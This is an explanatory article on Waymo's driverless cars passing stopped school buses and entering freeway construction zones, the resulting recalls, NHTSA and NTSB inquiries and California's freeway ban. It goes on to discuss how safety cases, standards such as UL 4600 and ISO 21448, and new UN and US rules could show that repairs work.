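Waymo's cars have passed stopped school buses at least 30 times. Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, though there are some exceptions on divided roads. Waymo's cars have also driven into closed construction zones on freeways. None of these incidents led to a crash, so Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes does not reflect them. By November 2026, Waymo had carried out a recall for each problem, NHTSA was investigating whether the school-bus recall had worked, and California had banned the cars from its freeways.

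### One bus in Atlanta

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a school bus that was letting children off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and continued down the bus's left side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an inquiry on 17 October, when it had no other incident on file.

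Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week, so NHTSA thought it highly likely that other Waymo cars had already done the same thing. High mileage makes a low crash rate more convincing, but it also makes it more likely that a failure seen once has happened more than once.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, gives the company's account of the cause. The software had long included a feature to stop the car from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A version released on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road. This version reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first violation that Waymo traced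 to it happened on 22 September.

The old feature had caused no such trouble before the predictions changed, so an engineer who reviewed the feature or the predictions alone could easily have missed the problem. Koopman asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* whether the behaviour was old or new. If it was old, Waymo had failed to notice it or failed to act. If it was new, safe miles on earlier software had not predicted how the cars would behave around school buses. Waymo's account supports the second possibility.

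Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October the company decided to release a software fix before its next regular update. All the affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, Waymo's safety board reviewed the problem, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to recall 3,067 driving systems, all of which already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 related citations, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

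### Violations after the update

Most of the known violations come from Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras that record passing cars. In a memo of 20 November, quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the school district counted five violations since Waymo wrote to it on 5 November. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law.

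Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, followed this up four days later in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). She noted that the district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a repair, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to suspend service. It believed its recent updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

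The five violations in the memo are weak evidence that the repair failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some of the cars involved may not have had it yet. Later violations are harder to explain that way. The district's count had risen to 24 by mid-January, and the NTSB lists incidents on 12 and 14 January.

Koopman points out that Waymo could have limited its service without suspending it, by putting safety drivers in the cars during school runs or by using the apps that track school buses to keep its cars away from them. He also argues that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. That comparison is a little unfair, since a fleet driving two million miles a week covers as much ground as 8,000 people who each drive 250. But those 8,000 people wouldn't all make the same mistake for the same reason, and Koopman reports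 that only 2% of drivers caught by Austin's cameras reoffend. He roughly estimates that Waymo's record around school buses is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

### The remote assistant's wrong answer

The best-documented violation had a different cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped on a street with two lanes in each direction and a turn lane, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

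The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, staff who advise the car from a distance while it still does the driving. The question was "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the Waymo waited, a fourth car passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

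Waymo's recall had changed the software so that getting out of a bus's way no longer took priority over waiting for it. On 12 January the car did wait, and it would probably have kept waiting if the assistant had answered "Yes" or not answered at all. The human backup in Austin turned a correct stop into a violation, whereas the one in Tempe failed to step in when the software was wrong.

Human error of this kind limits how safe better software can make the fleet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars send a request for help at one stopped bus in 20, and that assistants wrongly clear them to go once in 100 requests. The fleet will then pass one stopped bus in 2,000, even if the software never makes a mistake.

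Waymo could lower that limit by training its assistants better or by asking two of them. It could also let an assistant make the car more cautious at any time, but not release it while the car's sensors still detect an extended stop arm. The car would then wait unnecessarily whenever its sensors were wrong, but loading a school bus rarely takes more than a few minutes. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered "No", and a poor camera view would need a different fix from a badly worded question or a hurried worker.

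On 3 December, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the assistants' role around school buses and the criteria they or the software use to decide whether a car may proceed.

### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency opened it mainly because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair. NHTSA has not found that the repair failed, but it can ask for a new or wider recall if it reaches that finding.

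The number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), but Austin's figures allow a rough guess. At least 14 of the city's violations came before Waymo's letter of 5 November 2025. If NHTSA counted all of those, at least 15 incidents must have come after the repair for them to be the majority. Austin's total in mid-January allows for at most ten in that city by then, so the others would have happened later or elsewhere. But NHTSA's summary lists only eight citations from the Austin district, so it may have counted differently.

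Even if most of the incidents came after the repair, the repair may have made them less frequent, because the two periods differ in length. The faulty version was on the road for about two months before the repair, and NHTSA may have counted incidents over many more months afterwards. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 25 in the next seven months of school. The monthly rate would have fallen by almost two-thirds. The recall would still have failed to fix the behaviour in every car, which Waymo had promised to do.

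Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This deserves some weight, because Waymo received 12 related citations in about seven weeks in the autumn of 2025. At that rate, it would have received about 33 in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November 2026, excluding the summer holidays, so chance cannot explain why it received none.

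But a violation can lead to a citation only if someone detects it. Austin has cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a violation, as Koopman notes. In California, police could not issue a notice of noncompliance to the maker of a driverless car until 1 July 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Even the first violation in Waymo's recall report brought no citation. The claim is therefore good evidence of improvement in Austin, provided the cameras kept running, but much weaker evidence about cities without them.

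### Into the construction zones

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Its cars entered closed construction zones on at least four days in the following year:

| Date in 2026 | Place | Incursions | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Drove past ramp closure signs |
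| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between the cones that closed off the next lane |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame, California | 3 | Entered an active closure |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first 13 incidents. After the Phoenix incursions, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars better at detecting and responding to freeway closures. It restricted freeway driving again after the seven incidents in May. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride through a construction zone that month. He said the car sped up among the signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that he told his fiancée they were going to die.

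On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 driving systems. In the filing, Waymo attributes the incursions to one or both of two causes: the car doesn't recognise the lane closure, or it recognises the closure but wrongly treats another freeway hazard as more important to avoid. Better detection would fix only the first, and Waymo does not say how many incursions each caused.

The recall covers systems going back to March 2022, so the weakness probably existed long before Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways. By contrast, an update created the school-bus problem.

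The remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help. It began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated the whole driverless fleet by 29 June. (News reports generally date the return to July.)

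Three cars drove into the closure on US 101 a little over four months later. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive ahead of traffic to slow it down. A widely shared video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

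### The California order

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, for both commercial rides and driverless testing. It said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, and that the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*) and said it would keep testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

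The DMV could not have issued such an order a year earlier. Under its 2018 rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When Cruise's cars were blocking traffic and emergency crews in the summer of 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. After the pedestrian crash that October, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The new rules, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, hours, speeds or weather conditions, or require a person in the car.

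This makes it easier to act on a single kind of failure without giving up the benefits of cars that are safer on average. Waymo's 82% reduction comes from surface streets, and the order leaves the cars there, where the company says it provides more than half a million trips a week. If the cars are also much safer than human drivers on freeways, the ban will lead to more injuries, but neither Waymo nor the DMV has data from enough freeway miles to tell. Koopman, quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), called the order "more of a firm hand than we've seen before". He expected it to hurt Waymo's business mainly by making airport trips slower.

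To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The ban was still in force in late November 2026, when SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentioned two further recalls that Waymo had filed since.

Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and it called them "largely isolated incidents". The spring incursions also involved no injuries or collisions. But even if all 16 incursions in the table were independent, the absence of a collision would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as one in six. They were not independent, because 15 of them came in groups on three days, which also makes "isolated" a poor description.

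### What makes a failure a safety defect

The federal Vehicle Safety Act requires a recall when a vehicle or piece of equipment has a defect related to safety. It defines safety as performance that protects the public from an unreasonable risk both of accidents caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance and of death or injury when accidents happen. Requiring a recall therefore means establishing that the product has a defect and that the defect creates an unreasonable risk.

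Under NHTSA's guidance, the test for a defect is whether failures in normal use are more than trivial in number, and a dozen citations for the same behaviour in seven weeks very likely meet it. An unreasonable risk can exist even if nobody has been hurt. In a 1977 case about steering arms on old Cadillacs, a federal appeals court found such a risk even though the arms mostly broke at parking speeds. Waymo conceded a defect in both of its recalls, though it reported no collisions in either.

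Waymo's school-bus filing also compares the defective car with the same car without the defect, describing the danger as a higher risk of collision "relative to remaining stationary". NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) likewise states only that driving through a closed zone increases the risk of a crash. A published crash rate compares the whole fleet with human drivers, so it doesn't measure how much risk a defect adds.

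The fleet's average injury-crash rate would be a poor test of whether its software is safe. Between mid-September and 17 November 2025, the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles. At Waymo's published rates, it would have had about 12 injury crashes, against 68 for human drivers. If the school-bus defect had injured ten children in those nine weeks, the fleet's total would have risen to 22, which is 68% below the human figure, but the software would still have needed fixing.

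Miles driven are also the wrong measure of exposure to this defect, since most miles include no school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. If the fleet met 2,000 stopped buses a week (an invented figure), the 12 citations in seven weeks would be about one per 1,200 encounters. Measured against the fleet's mileage, the same 12 citations come to less than one per million miles.

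Kalra and Groves warn that delay can lead to deaths. That is a good argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, but it does not justify leaving a known defect in place, because repairing the software removes the danger and keeps the benefit. It is an even weaker argument against an order limited to freeways.

### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, in an incident unrelated to the two recalls, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo, which was empty, was travelling at 17 mph and braked before hitting her. She had minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

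Waymo said that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the girl, and that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car's quick braking spared her most of the force. But the model compares how hard the car and a human would brake once the girl appeared, with both starting at 17 mph. A careful driver who saw a line of cars dropping off children might already have slowed to 10 mph. With half a second to react and hard braking, a car needs about 26 feet to stop from 17 mph and about 12 feet from 10 mph.

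NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether the car was cautious enough. The agency's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) refers to the time of day, the nearby school and the young pedestrians. In effect, NHTSA is asking whether the software allows for people hidden between vehicles, a hazard developers have known about for years.

### Showing that a repair works

By Koopman's count, Waymo had failed twice to fix the school-bus problem by early 2026, and he asks how anyone can trust a company that says for a third time that it has fixed something. At a minimum, Waymo should replay the recorded failures with the new software, as Uber did after the Tempe crash, though passing those tests would show little about how the software handles other situations.

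A better test uses variations, such as a bus on a curve, two buses in a row, or a bus seen from a side street. The company can also withhold some recorded incidents from the engineers and use them only for the final test. If the car has no failures in 300 encounters chosen at random from real driving, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate for such encounters below about 1 in 100.

Engineers also have to look for other causes of the same failure. This is the fault tree again, with "the car passes a stopped school bus" as the top event and an OR gate below it:

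| Possible cause | Evidence that a repair covers it |
|---|---|
| The software fails to recognise the bus or its signals | Detection tests with many types of bus, angles and lighting conditions |
| The car stops, then moves to get out of the bus's way | Replays and variations of the incidents from autumn 2025 |
| A remote assistant wrongly clears the car to go | Trials in which assistants judge recorded scenes, with a count of wrong answers |
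| A later update changes how the car predicts the bus's movements | The same tests, repeated before every release |

The November 2025 repair targeted the second row and included some unspecified improvements to behaviour around school buses. The 12 January violation belongs to the third row, so perfect results in the second would not have prevented it.

Waymo's freeway repairs also lagged behind the failures. In April the cars drove past signs on closed ramps, and Waymo worked on how they handled closures. In May the cars entered closed areas from the next lane by driving between the cones. The June remedy was broader, but it improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and police can run a traffic break on any stretch of freeway. The three incursions on 5 November are stronger evidence against the remedy, because it was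 meant to handle closed construction zones.

Repairs can also cause new failures. Waymo now gives construction zones more weight relative to other hazards. The only safe way out of a blocked lane may sometimes be through the cones, and a car that now avoids them too strongly could stop in fast traffic. Regression tests of the repair should therefore include such scenes.

Even then, only driving on public roads can confirm that the tests were realistic. Suppose again that the fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week, and that Waymo wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars illegally pass no more than one in 10,000. It would need 30,000 encounters without a violation, which would take 15 school weeks. In the 12 days it took to install the November 2025 repair, the whole fleet would have met only about 3,500 buses, too few to rule out a rate of one in 1,200. Until it has enough evidence,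 Waymo can keep safety drivers in the cars or avoid the hazard.

The wait is likely to be longer for freeway closures, because each closure has its own layout of signs, cones and lanes, and a hundred cars passing the same one provide little more evidence than a single car. The DMV has also asked Waymo for evidence about "other roadway situations". Replaying the November incidents cannot provide this, so Waymo will have to argue from how the software works that it can handle closures and police operations unlike any it has encountered.

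## Rules that ask for a safety case

Waymo must now give the California DMV something close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Several governments want makers of driverless cars to produce a safety case before the cars go on sale.

The usual alternative is a list of tests. US federal vehicle standards have to be specific and objective, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles' compliance, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This works well for a headlamp, which either gives enough light at a set distance or doesn't. For an automated driving system, the list would cover only the situations its writers had thought of, and a developer could tune the car to pass the tests. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment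 of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes two kinds of requirement in the existing UN Regulation No. 157. One sets a following distance, which a tester can measure. The other forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. No single test can establish compliance with the second, because somebody first has to argue which collisions qualify.

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, found a similar gap in the standards for industrial machinery. Those standards give each safety function an integrity level and list the measures that engineers must apply at that level. They don't set out the argument that these measures make the software safe, so an auditor can check off every measure without noticing that the argument no longer holds for a learned system. Learned models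 for common classification tasks are also wrong between once in 10 and once in 1,000 times, whereas a function at the strictest level may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. A developer who uses such a model has to argue that the rest of the machine compensates for its errors, and that argument will be different for every machine.

### A safety case for school buses

A safety case begins with a claim, a statement that could turn out to be false. The argument divides it into smaller claims and explains why the main claim is true if all the smaller ones are. Evidence, such as test results, supports the smaller claims. Assumptions are what must be true of the world for the reasoning to work. Many engineers also write down defeaters, conditions that would undermine a claim or a step in the argument even if all the evidence is genuine.

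Suppose a company claims that its automated driving system drives past at most 10 of every 100,000 school buses that are picking up or dropping off children. The figures are invented. The "allowance" is the number of failures per 100,000 buses allowed under each smaller claim.

| Smaller claim | Allowance | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a school bus with its signals on | 4 | Detection tests on recorded buses | Buses in a new city look like the recorded ones | A district uses white vans |
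| The car stops and waits until the signals go off | 3 | Replays and simulated variations | The simulated traffic behaves realistically | A software update changes how the car predicts movement |
| A remote assistant does not wrongly clear the car to go | 2 | Trials with recorded scenes | Assistants are as careful on a night shift as in a trial | A blurred camera view |

The three allowances add up to 9, which leaves 1 for causes that nobody has listed. The sum is valid whether or not the causes are independent.

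Writing the safety case down can expose a problem before any car is on the road. In the earlier remote-assistance example, cars request help at one bus in 20, and assistants answer one request in 100 wrongly. Their mistakes alone cause 50 failures per 100,000 buses, five times the number allowed for the whole system. Requiring two assistants to agree would cut this to 0.5 only if their mistakes were independent, but a blurred picture could mislead both.

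Suppose an electrical fault disables a bus's lights and stop arm, and the driver holds up a hand-held sign while children cross. The car recognises a bus with its signals off and drives on. All three smaller claims are still true, and so are the test results behind them. The error is in the step from the smaller claims to the main one, where the engineers assumed that a bus letting children off always has its signals on. Nobody wrote this assumption down, so nobody checked it. The allowance of 1 was supposed to cover such cases, but it is the only number in the argument not based on a test.

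Monitoring in service can catch this if it measures the main claim directly. Suppose again that the fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week. If the main claim is true, it will have at most 0.2 failures a week on average, and the chance of two or more in one week is

1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2) ≈ 1.8%.

The company could therefore set an alarm to go off after two failures in a week. This would happen by chance only about once in 57 weeks of school, but in about half of all weeks if the true rate were one failure per 1,200 buses. No alarm can protect the children at the first bus, because it goes off only after the cars have failed. The company also needs more than the cars' own logs to count failures, since a car that wrongly classifies passing a bus as legal won't record a violation. Cameras on the buses, like those in Austin, can record violations that the car misses.

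### What UL 4600 makes a developer address

UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published in 2020 by UL, an American safety organisation. Koopman was its main author. It is a very long set of prompts about what the safety case has to address, including hazards, machine learning, interaction with people, software engineering, data, maintenance and how the company measures safety after release. It contains no driving test, stopping distance or maximum crash rate.

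The prompts come in four strengths. A developer must respond to the mandatory prompts and may omit a required one only if it cannot apply to the product. A developer who omits a highly recommended prompt must give a written reason, and the recommended prompts are optional. The standard also lists pitfalls, many of them familiar from earlier failures, which may lead engineers to consider hazards they had never thought about. The developer decides how to address each prompt. For school buses, one company might use better cameras while another might keep its cars off the route during school runs, and both could conform.

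This makes UL 4600 much harder to satisfy by tuning a car to known tests. But a developer chooses the level of risk it considers acceptable, so it could conform to the standard with a target that a regulator would reject. The prompts also help only with hazards that someone has already encountered.

For the rest, the standard depends on safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a particular claim in the case. The alarm at two missed buses a week is an example. Crossing the threshold casts doubt on the claim even if nobody was hurt, and the developer has to change either the car or the argument. The developer also has to revisit the case when something the case relies on changes. For Waymo's update of August 2025, that would have meant checking which older features used the predictions being replaced.

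### How ISO 21448 shrinks the unknown part

UL 4600 deals with what the finished argument must contain, and ISO 21448 with the work that produces much of the evidence. Its grid of known and unknown scenarios comes with a process, which in simplified form runs as follows:

1. Engineers describe what the system should do and its operating domain.
2. They identify the harm it could cause with nothing broken, and set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk they will accept.
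3. They look for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that would trigger them.
4. They improve the system or narrow its operating domain.
5. They test the hazardous scenarios they know about, then search for ones they don't.
6. They decide whether the evidence justifies release, and keep watching afterwards.

Whenever engineers discover a new scenario, they return to an earlier step. If a road test reveals a bus with dead lights, for example, they add it to the known scenarios, change the software and test again. To decide how much searching is enough, they set a validation target, such as a number of miles without a certain failure. The 3/n rule is one way to calculate that target from the acceptance criterion.

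Op den Camp and de Gelder describe how engineers can estimate the risk from known scenarios by multiplying how often each one occurs by the chance of a crash and the severity of the result, then adding up the products. A simplified example, again with invented numbers, ignores severity. If other drivers cut in front of the car 2,000 times per million miles, and one in 100,000 of these cut-ins leads to a crash, cut-ins contribute 0.02 crashes per million miles. If pedestrians step out from between parked vehicles 50 times per million miles and the car hits one in 1,000, they add 0.05, for a total of 0.07. But a scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is, so even with perfect figures for the listed scenarios, the total is only a minimum.

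Two methods can reduce what is missing. European research projects are connecting separate scenario databases, which would let one developer test its cars in situations that only another has recorded. Ullrich and colleagues describe software that compares what a car's sensors pick up with the data used in training, and flags scenes that look too different. It could flag a parade float that no one had anticipated, but it would probably miss the bus with dead lights, which looks just like a parked bus.

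### Three tests for the risk that remains

Even with a good process, somebody must decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. The standards require the absence of unreasonable risk, which ISO 26262 defines as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context according to society's moral concepts. ISO 21448 uses the same idea. The definition contains no number, so engineers have to supply a more concrete criterion.

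In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister held that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving, "a positive balance of risks". Op den Camp and de Gelder define the test more strictly, requiring the automated driving system to cause fewer injuries and deaths than a *state-of-the-art* human-driven vehicle. This is harder than outperforming the average car on the road, because a new car may brake for pedestrians by itself.

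Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The second aim is similar to the German test.

These tests can give different results for the same fleet. In an invented example, a fleet drives 100 million miles with its first software and another 100 million after an update. On the same streets, average human drivers would have 400 injury crashes per 100 million miles, and careful, competent drivers would have 200. Before the update, the company knows of no hazard that it could still reduce at reasonable cost.

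| | First software | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 250 | 150 |
| Stopped school buses illegally passed | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Positive risk balance | Pass | Pass |
| Careful and competent driver | Fail | Pass on crashes, fail on behaviour |
| No unreasonable risk | Arguable pass | Fail |

With the first software, the fleet does less harm than ordinary traffic but more than careful drivers would. A regulator could still call its risk reasonable because no practical fixes remain. The update prevents 100 injury crashes but creates a defect around school buses. Although the balance of risks improves, a known and repairable danger to children is hard to call reasonable. American defect law takes a similar approach.

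The updated fleet drives like a careful and competent person if the phrase refers to results, with 150 crashes against 200, but not if it refers to conduct, because careful drivers stop for school buses. In May 2026, Britain suggested guidance on the matching phrase in the UN rules that would allow either reading. Manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, either through a reference driver or through behaviour, according to *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. This flexibility would also let a manufacturer choose the reading that suits its car.

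Careful and competent driving is difficult to measure. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a method in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and judge how well they drive, so that researchers can turn the judgments into formulas. So far the method is a proof of concept that covers keeping a distance from the car ahead on a highway. They say that covering other scenarios and Europe's different driving cultures would take far more work.

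Positive risk balance is easier to measure, but it allows risk to move from one group to another. Suppose 80 of the 400 crashes involving human drivers injure a pedestrian, compared with 120 of the fleet's first 250 crashes. Total harm has fallen, but pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the cars, are 50% more likely to be hurt.

The European Union has come closest to setting a numerical limit. In a footnote to its 2022 type-approval regulation for automated driving (No. 2022/1426), it suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for putting an ADS on the market. By the 3/n rule, a company would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. Nobody can do that before a car goes on sale, so a company would still need to argue that its car meets the limit.

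### Where the rules stand in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, governments at the UN's vehicle standards forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, test in credible conditions, show that their automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring the cars after release. The cars must also match or exceed a competent human driver. The rules combine two of the three tests, and a car that fails either one should not get approval.

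The draft centred on the safety case. Sidley describes requirements without numerical thresholds, such as that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision". According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Much will therefore depend on how officials assess the safety cases they receive. The guidance meant to help them was still a draft in the spring, and a revised version was expected in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

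The rules exist in two nearly identical forms because countries belong to different treaties. One is UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the agreement's 62 parties voted, all in favour, and that a car approved in one of these countries can be sold in the others without further checks. The authority that reads the safety case first therefore has a heavy responsibility. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the draft set competence requirements for approval authorities, but when Switzerland asked whether these also covered the receiving countries, Britain answered that they applied only to the authority granting the approval.

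The other form is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, which the United States, Canada and China supported. It provides no mutual recognition, and each country has to complete its own rulemaking before the regulation becomes enforceable there, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Reports about timing conflict, probably because there are two treaties. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, while the secretary of the working party behind them told reporters that they would do so in January 2027. Bennett Jones applies the shorter period to the 1998 version, so the January date most likely applies to Regulation No. 185. On that timetable, no car can yet have approval under it.

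Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but has not yet made the rules needed to apply it. The transport secretary will authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Regulations and a statement of safety principles will set out how a company must prove this. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that the company submit a safety case. In June 2025 the government asked for evidence on the principles and said it would allow trials of driverless taxis from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify certain safety information, a provision relevant to the Cruise case.

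No federal rule in the United States requires a safety case. NHTSA asked for comments on the UN draft in January 2026, partly to inform any future domestic action (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Sidley thought the country would almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in February, would forbid the sale of an automated driving system (ADS) unless its manufacturer has developed a safety case supporting the conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk. NHTSA would have to issue a standard requiring such a case by 30 September 2027. The manufacturer would need a case for each version of the ADS, which is a good response to defects that updates introduce. The case would also have to explain how the car responds to emergency vehicles and school buses.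 But this duty covers only objects and events "likely to be present", so a manufacturer could leave out unlikely ones, such as a horse-drawn cart.

The bill passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11. It was still pending before the full committee on 1 May, according to the Reason opinion piece *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026). The piece also describes a rival Senate bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, which would make manufacturers define an operating domain and prohibit driving outside it. The House bill's details may change, since a replacement text exists.

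The House bill would bar states from prohibiting the sale or introduction of an automated driving system whose manufacturer has developed a safety case, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. It is unclear whether this would block an order like California's freeway ban, which limits where the cars drive rather than their sale.

The Trump administration is also working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July. If these become ordinary federal standards, they will have to be specific and objective, so the country could end up with a list of tests after all.

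### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that engineers who have to show in a safety case that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also pointed out that there was little research on whether safety cases improve safety.

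The standard example of a failed safety case is that of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, an aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, had left about 40% of the listed hazards open and about 30% unclassified. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case saw the search for hazards as a formality, because they assumed that an aircraft type that had flown for some 30 years was safe anyway.

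Defenders of safety cases usually reply first that someone independent should review them. UL 4600 requires independent review, though the reviewer may work for the same company if sufficiently separate from the project. A reviewer with no stake in the launch is more likely to notice a weak step. But the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had supported the sign-off without properly checking the work. Independent review helps only if the reviewer has the time and skill to check the case and a reason to reject a weak one.

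Another reply builds Leveson's own advice into the method. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute proposed that engineers list the reasons to doubt each claim, called defeaters, and gain confidence only by eliminating them. If they have ruled out three of four reasons to doubt that the car recognises school buses, the fourth stays visible in the case until someone deals with it. This improves on collecting favourable test results because it rewards engineers for finding problems. But engineers can list only the defeaters they think of, so one who never imagines a bus with dead lights will leave it out.

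Performance indicators tracked after release depend less on anyone's ability to imagine hazards. A count of school buses wrongly passed goes up whatever the cause, including causes missing from the safety case. This is the best of the replies for hazards that nobody has listed, but also the slowest, because the public has to encounter the hazard first. It also depends on companies choosing thresholds honestly, since a company that wants to avoid an alarm can set the threshold at ten buses a week instead of two, or count only the incidents that led to citations.

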